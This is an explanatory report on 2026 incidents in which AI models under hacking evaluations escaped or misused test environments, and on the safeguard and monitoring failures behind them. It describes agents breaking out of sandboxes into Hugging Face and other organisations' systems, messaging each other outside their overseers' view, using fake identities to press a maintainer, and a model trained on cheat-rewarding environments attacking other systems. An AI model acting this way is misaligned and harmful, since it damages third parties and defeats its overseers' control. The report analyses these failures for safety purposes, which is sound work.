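In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", but the models found previously unknown flaws in it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems.

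OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. But the evaluation measured how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and a model good enough at this can also find them in the environment. The environment therefore had to withstand a model better at hacking than any OpenAI had yet measured.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and Axios reports the alert in June.

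| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others, and agents reaching the internet, both without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident; it resumed the evaluations within days |
| 11 July | Models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers |
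| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its models with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the models before they reached Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents were exchanging messages, although another team had noticed the messages in May. The repairs happened to wipe the messages, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate.

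OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the events of 27 June show. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

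The evaluation also lacked the protections that come with OpenAI's products. In later tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A safety case for ChatGPT would therefore have provided little evidence about how the same model would behave in this evaluation. The difficulty of the test made things worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident.

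OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have given a timely warning, because its Critical level for hacking concerns flaws in many systems, whereas a few flaws in one environment were enough here. It would have been more useful for OpenAI to state a limit for the environment itself, for example that it was suitable only for models that had never found a new flaw in comparable software.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

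OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs of internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

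Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up and left the environment connected to the internet, so these models did not have to break out. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems.

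The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but three uncontrolled cases are far too few to decide how tightly to contain the next model.

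The condition that failed was the lack of internet access. Anthropic had stated it in the prompt for every run, but neither company had checked that it was true. Without such a check, publishing a statement that the tests were safe only in isolation would not have helped. Anthropic's February lapse condition about egregious misbehaviour would not have helped either, because it applies only once someone has seen the misbehaviour.

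Anthropic did look at evaluation transcripts, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample, after the fact. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have included at least one of the six about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9^6). For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 39%.

### Internet access given on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, the testers had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so no isolation from the internet failed. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer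 refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general-purpose security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. AISI also says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A lapse condition would have suited this case well, because AISI routinely measures hacking ability and could have named a score at which it would review internet access. The review might not have changed the decision, though, since AISI had not anticipated that agents would use the access to target real people.

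### Traffic that never reached the filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the weaker class of attacker that Anthropic considers.

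This safeguard failed without any attacker becoming stronger, and a red team could have attacked the filters for thousands of hours without finding the gap. Anthropic took about eleven months to notice it and disclosed it four months later, in August. Its February Risk Report had not considered these platforms. The company has since changed the rating it gave itself in February from "very low" to "low", which ai.rud.is calls a "quiet" revision.

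To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse. This leaves some doubt about the red-teamers, because Anthropic accepts that an attacker could probably have been hired as one. If one of the 378 transcripts had come from such a person, staff would have had only an 8% chance of reading it.

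Anthropic might have found the gap by listing every route by which people reach its models, with the safeguards on each, because whoever compiled the list would have had to check the contractor platforms. It could also have compared the number of answers its models gave each day with the number its filters examined, which would have differed by about 400,000. A published claim about which attackers the filters could stop would not have revealed the gap. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

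### How long each failure lasted

| Case | Failure began | Organisation began to stop it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test environment | 26 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 54 days |
| Anthropic's test environment | April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | About three months |
| AISI's internet access | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Three days |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms | May 2025 | April 2026 | About eleven months |

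The company in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case allows itself one month to respond to a problem. Only AISI noticed its problem within that time. The longest failure, a switched-off filter, was also the hardest to notice because it caused no outage or unusual traffic. A developer that promises to respond within a month therefore needs to check regularly that its safeguards are running, even when nothing seems wrong.

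### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It then built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

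Outside testers now have to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic also asks them to tell a model not to use the internet rather than that it has no internet access. If the environment is misconfigured and does have access, the instruction still applies, whereas the description would mislead the model.

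These rules deal with the conditions that failed in July, but the models' training may also have contributed. Anthropic suspects that some training environments rewarded cheating. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it had found problems in more than 10% of the environments. To test this suspicion, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as serious. The experiment shows that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents.

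### The November delay and its critics

On 30 November Anthropic announced further restrictions, this time not in response to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI's risks depend heavily on how carefully companies build it, so they need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The table shows three of the measures and what would end each one.

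| Measure | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Delay training of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Anthropic's misuse filters reach the standard it thinks more capable models need |
| Wait before using a new frontier model for research into better capabilities | 14 days pass |

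Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had found its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. In these cases, a developer noticed that its safeguards would not cover a more capable model and held back before anything went wrong. Earlier in November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

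Only the 14-day wait has an end that outsiders could check. Anthropic announced no pass mark for security, alignment or the filters. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the training delay might be just a normal gap between training runs, and another replies that Anthropic is taking several other costly steps. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. These moves make it less likely that the delay is an empty gesture, but they don't show what Anthropic has to achieve by January.

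Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate slightly understates the effect.

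Anthropic wanted the delay mainly for time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and the estimate does not measure that benefit. Six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. But the value depends on how much the safeguards improve by January, which outsiders will find hard to judge without a published standard.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic repeated it for every new model. Lifland's median estimate is a delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research, and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days, which would delay the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay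 superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their figures come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they do not independently confirm Lifland's.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He points out that even if Anthropic were six model generations away from losing control, the waits would add up to only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei responds to arguments like this by saying that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says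 Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Lifland doubts that the risk can become very small without many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. He also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow down. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers to block the training or release of new models until safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power, which a regulator could enforce without deciding whether any safeguard is strong enough. Amodei's approach requires that decision for every new model.
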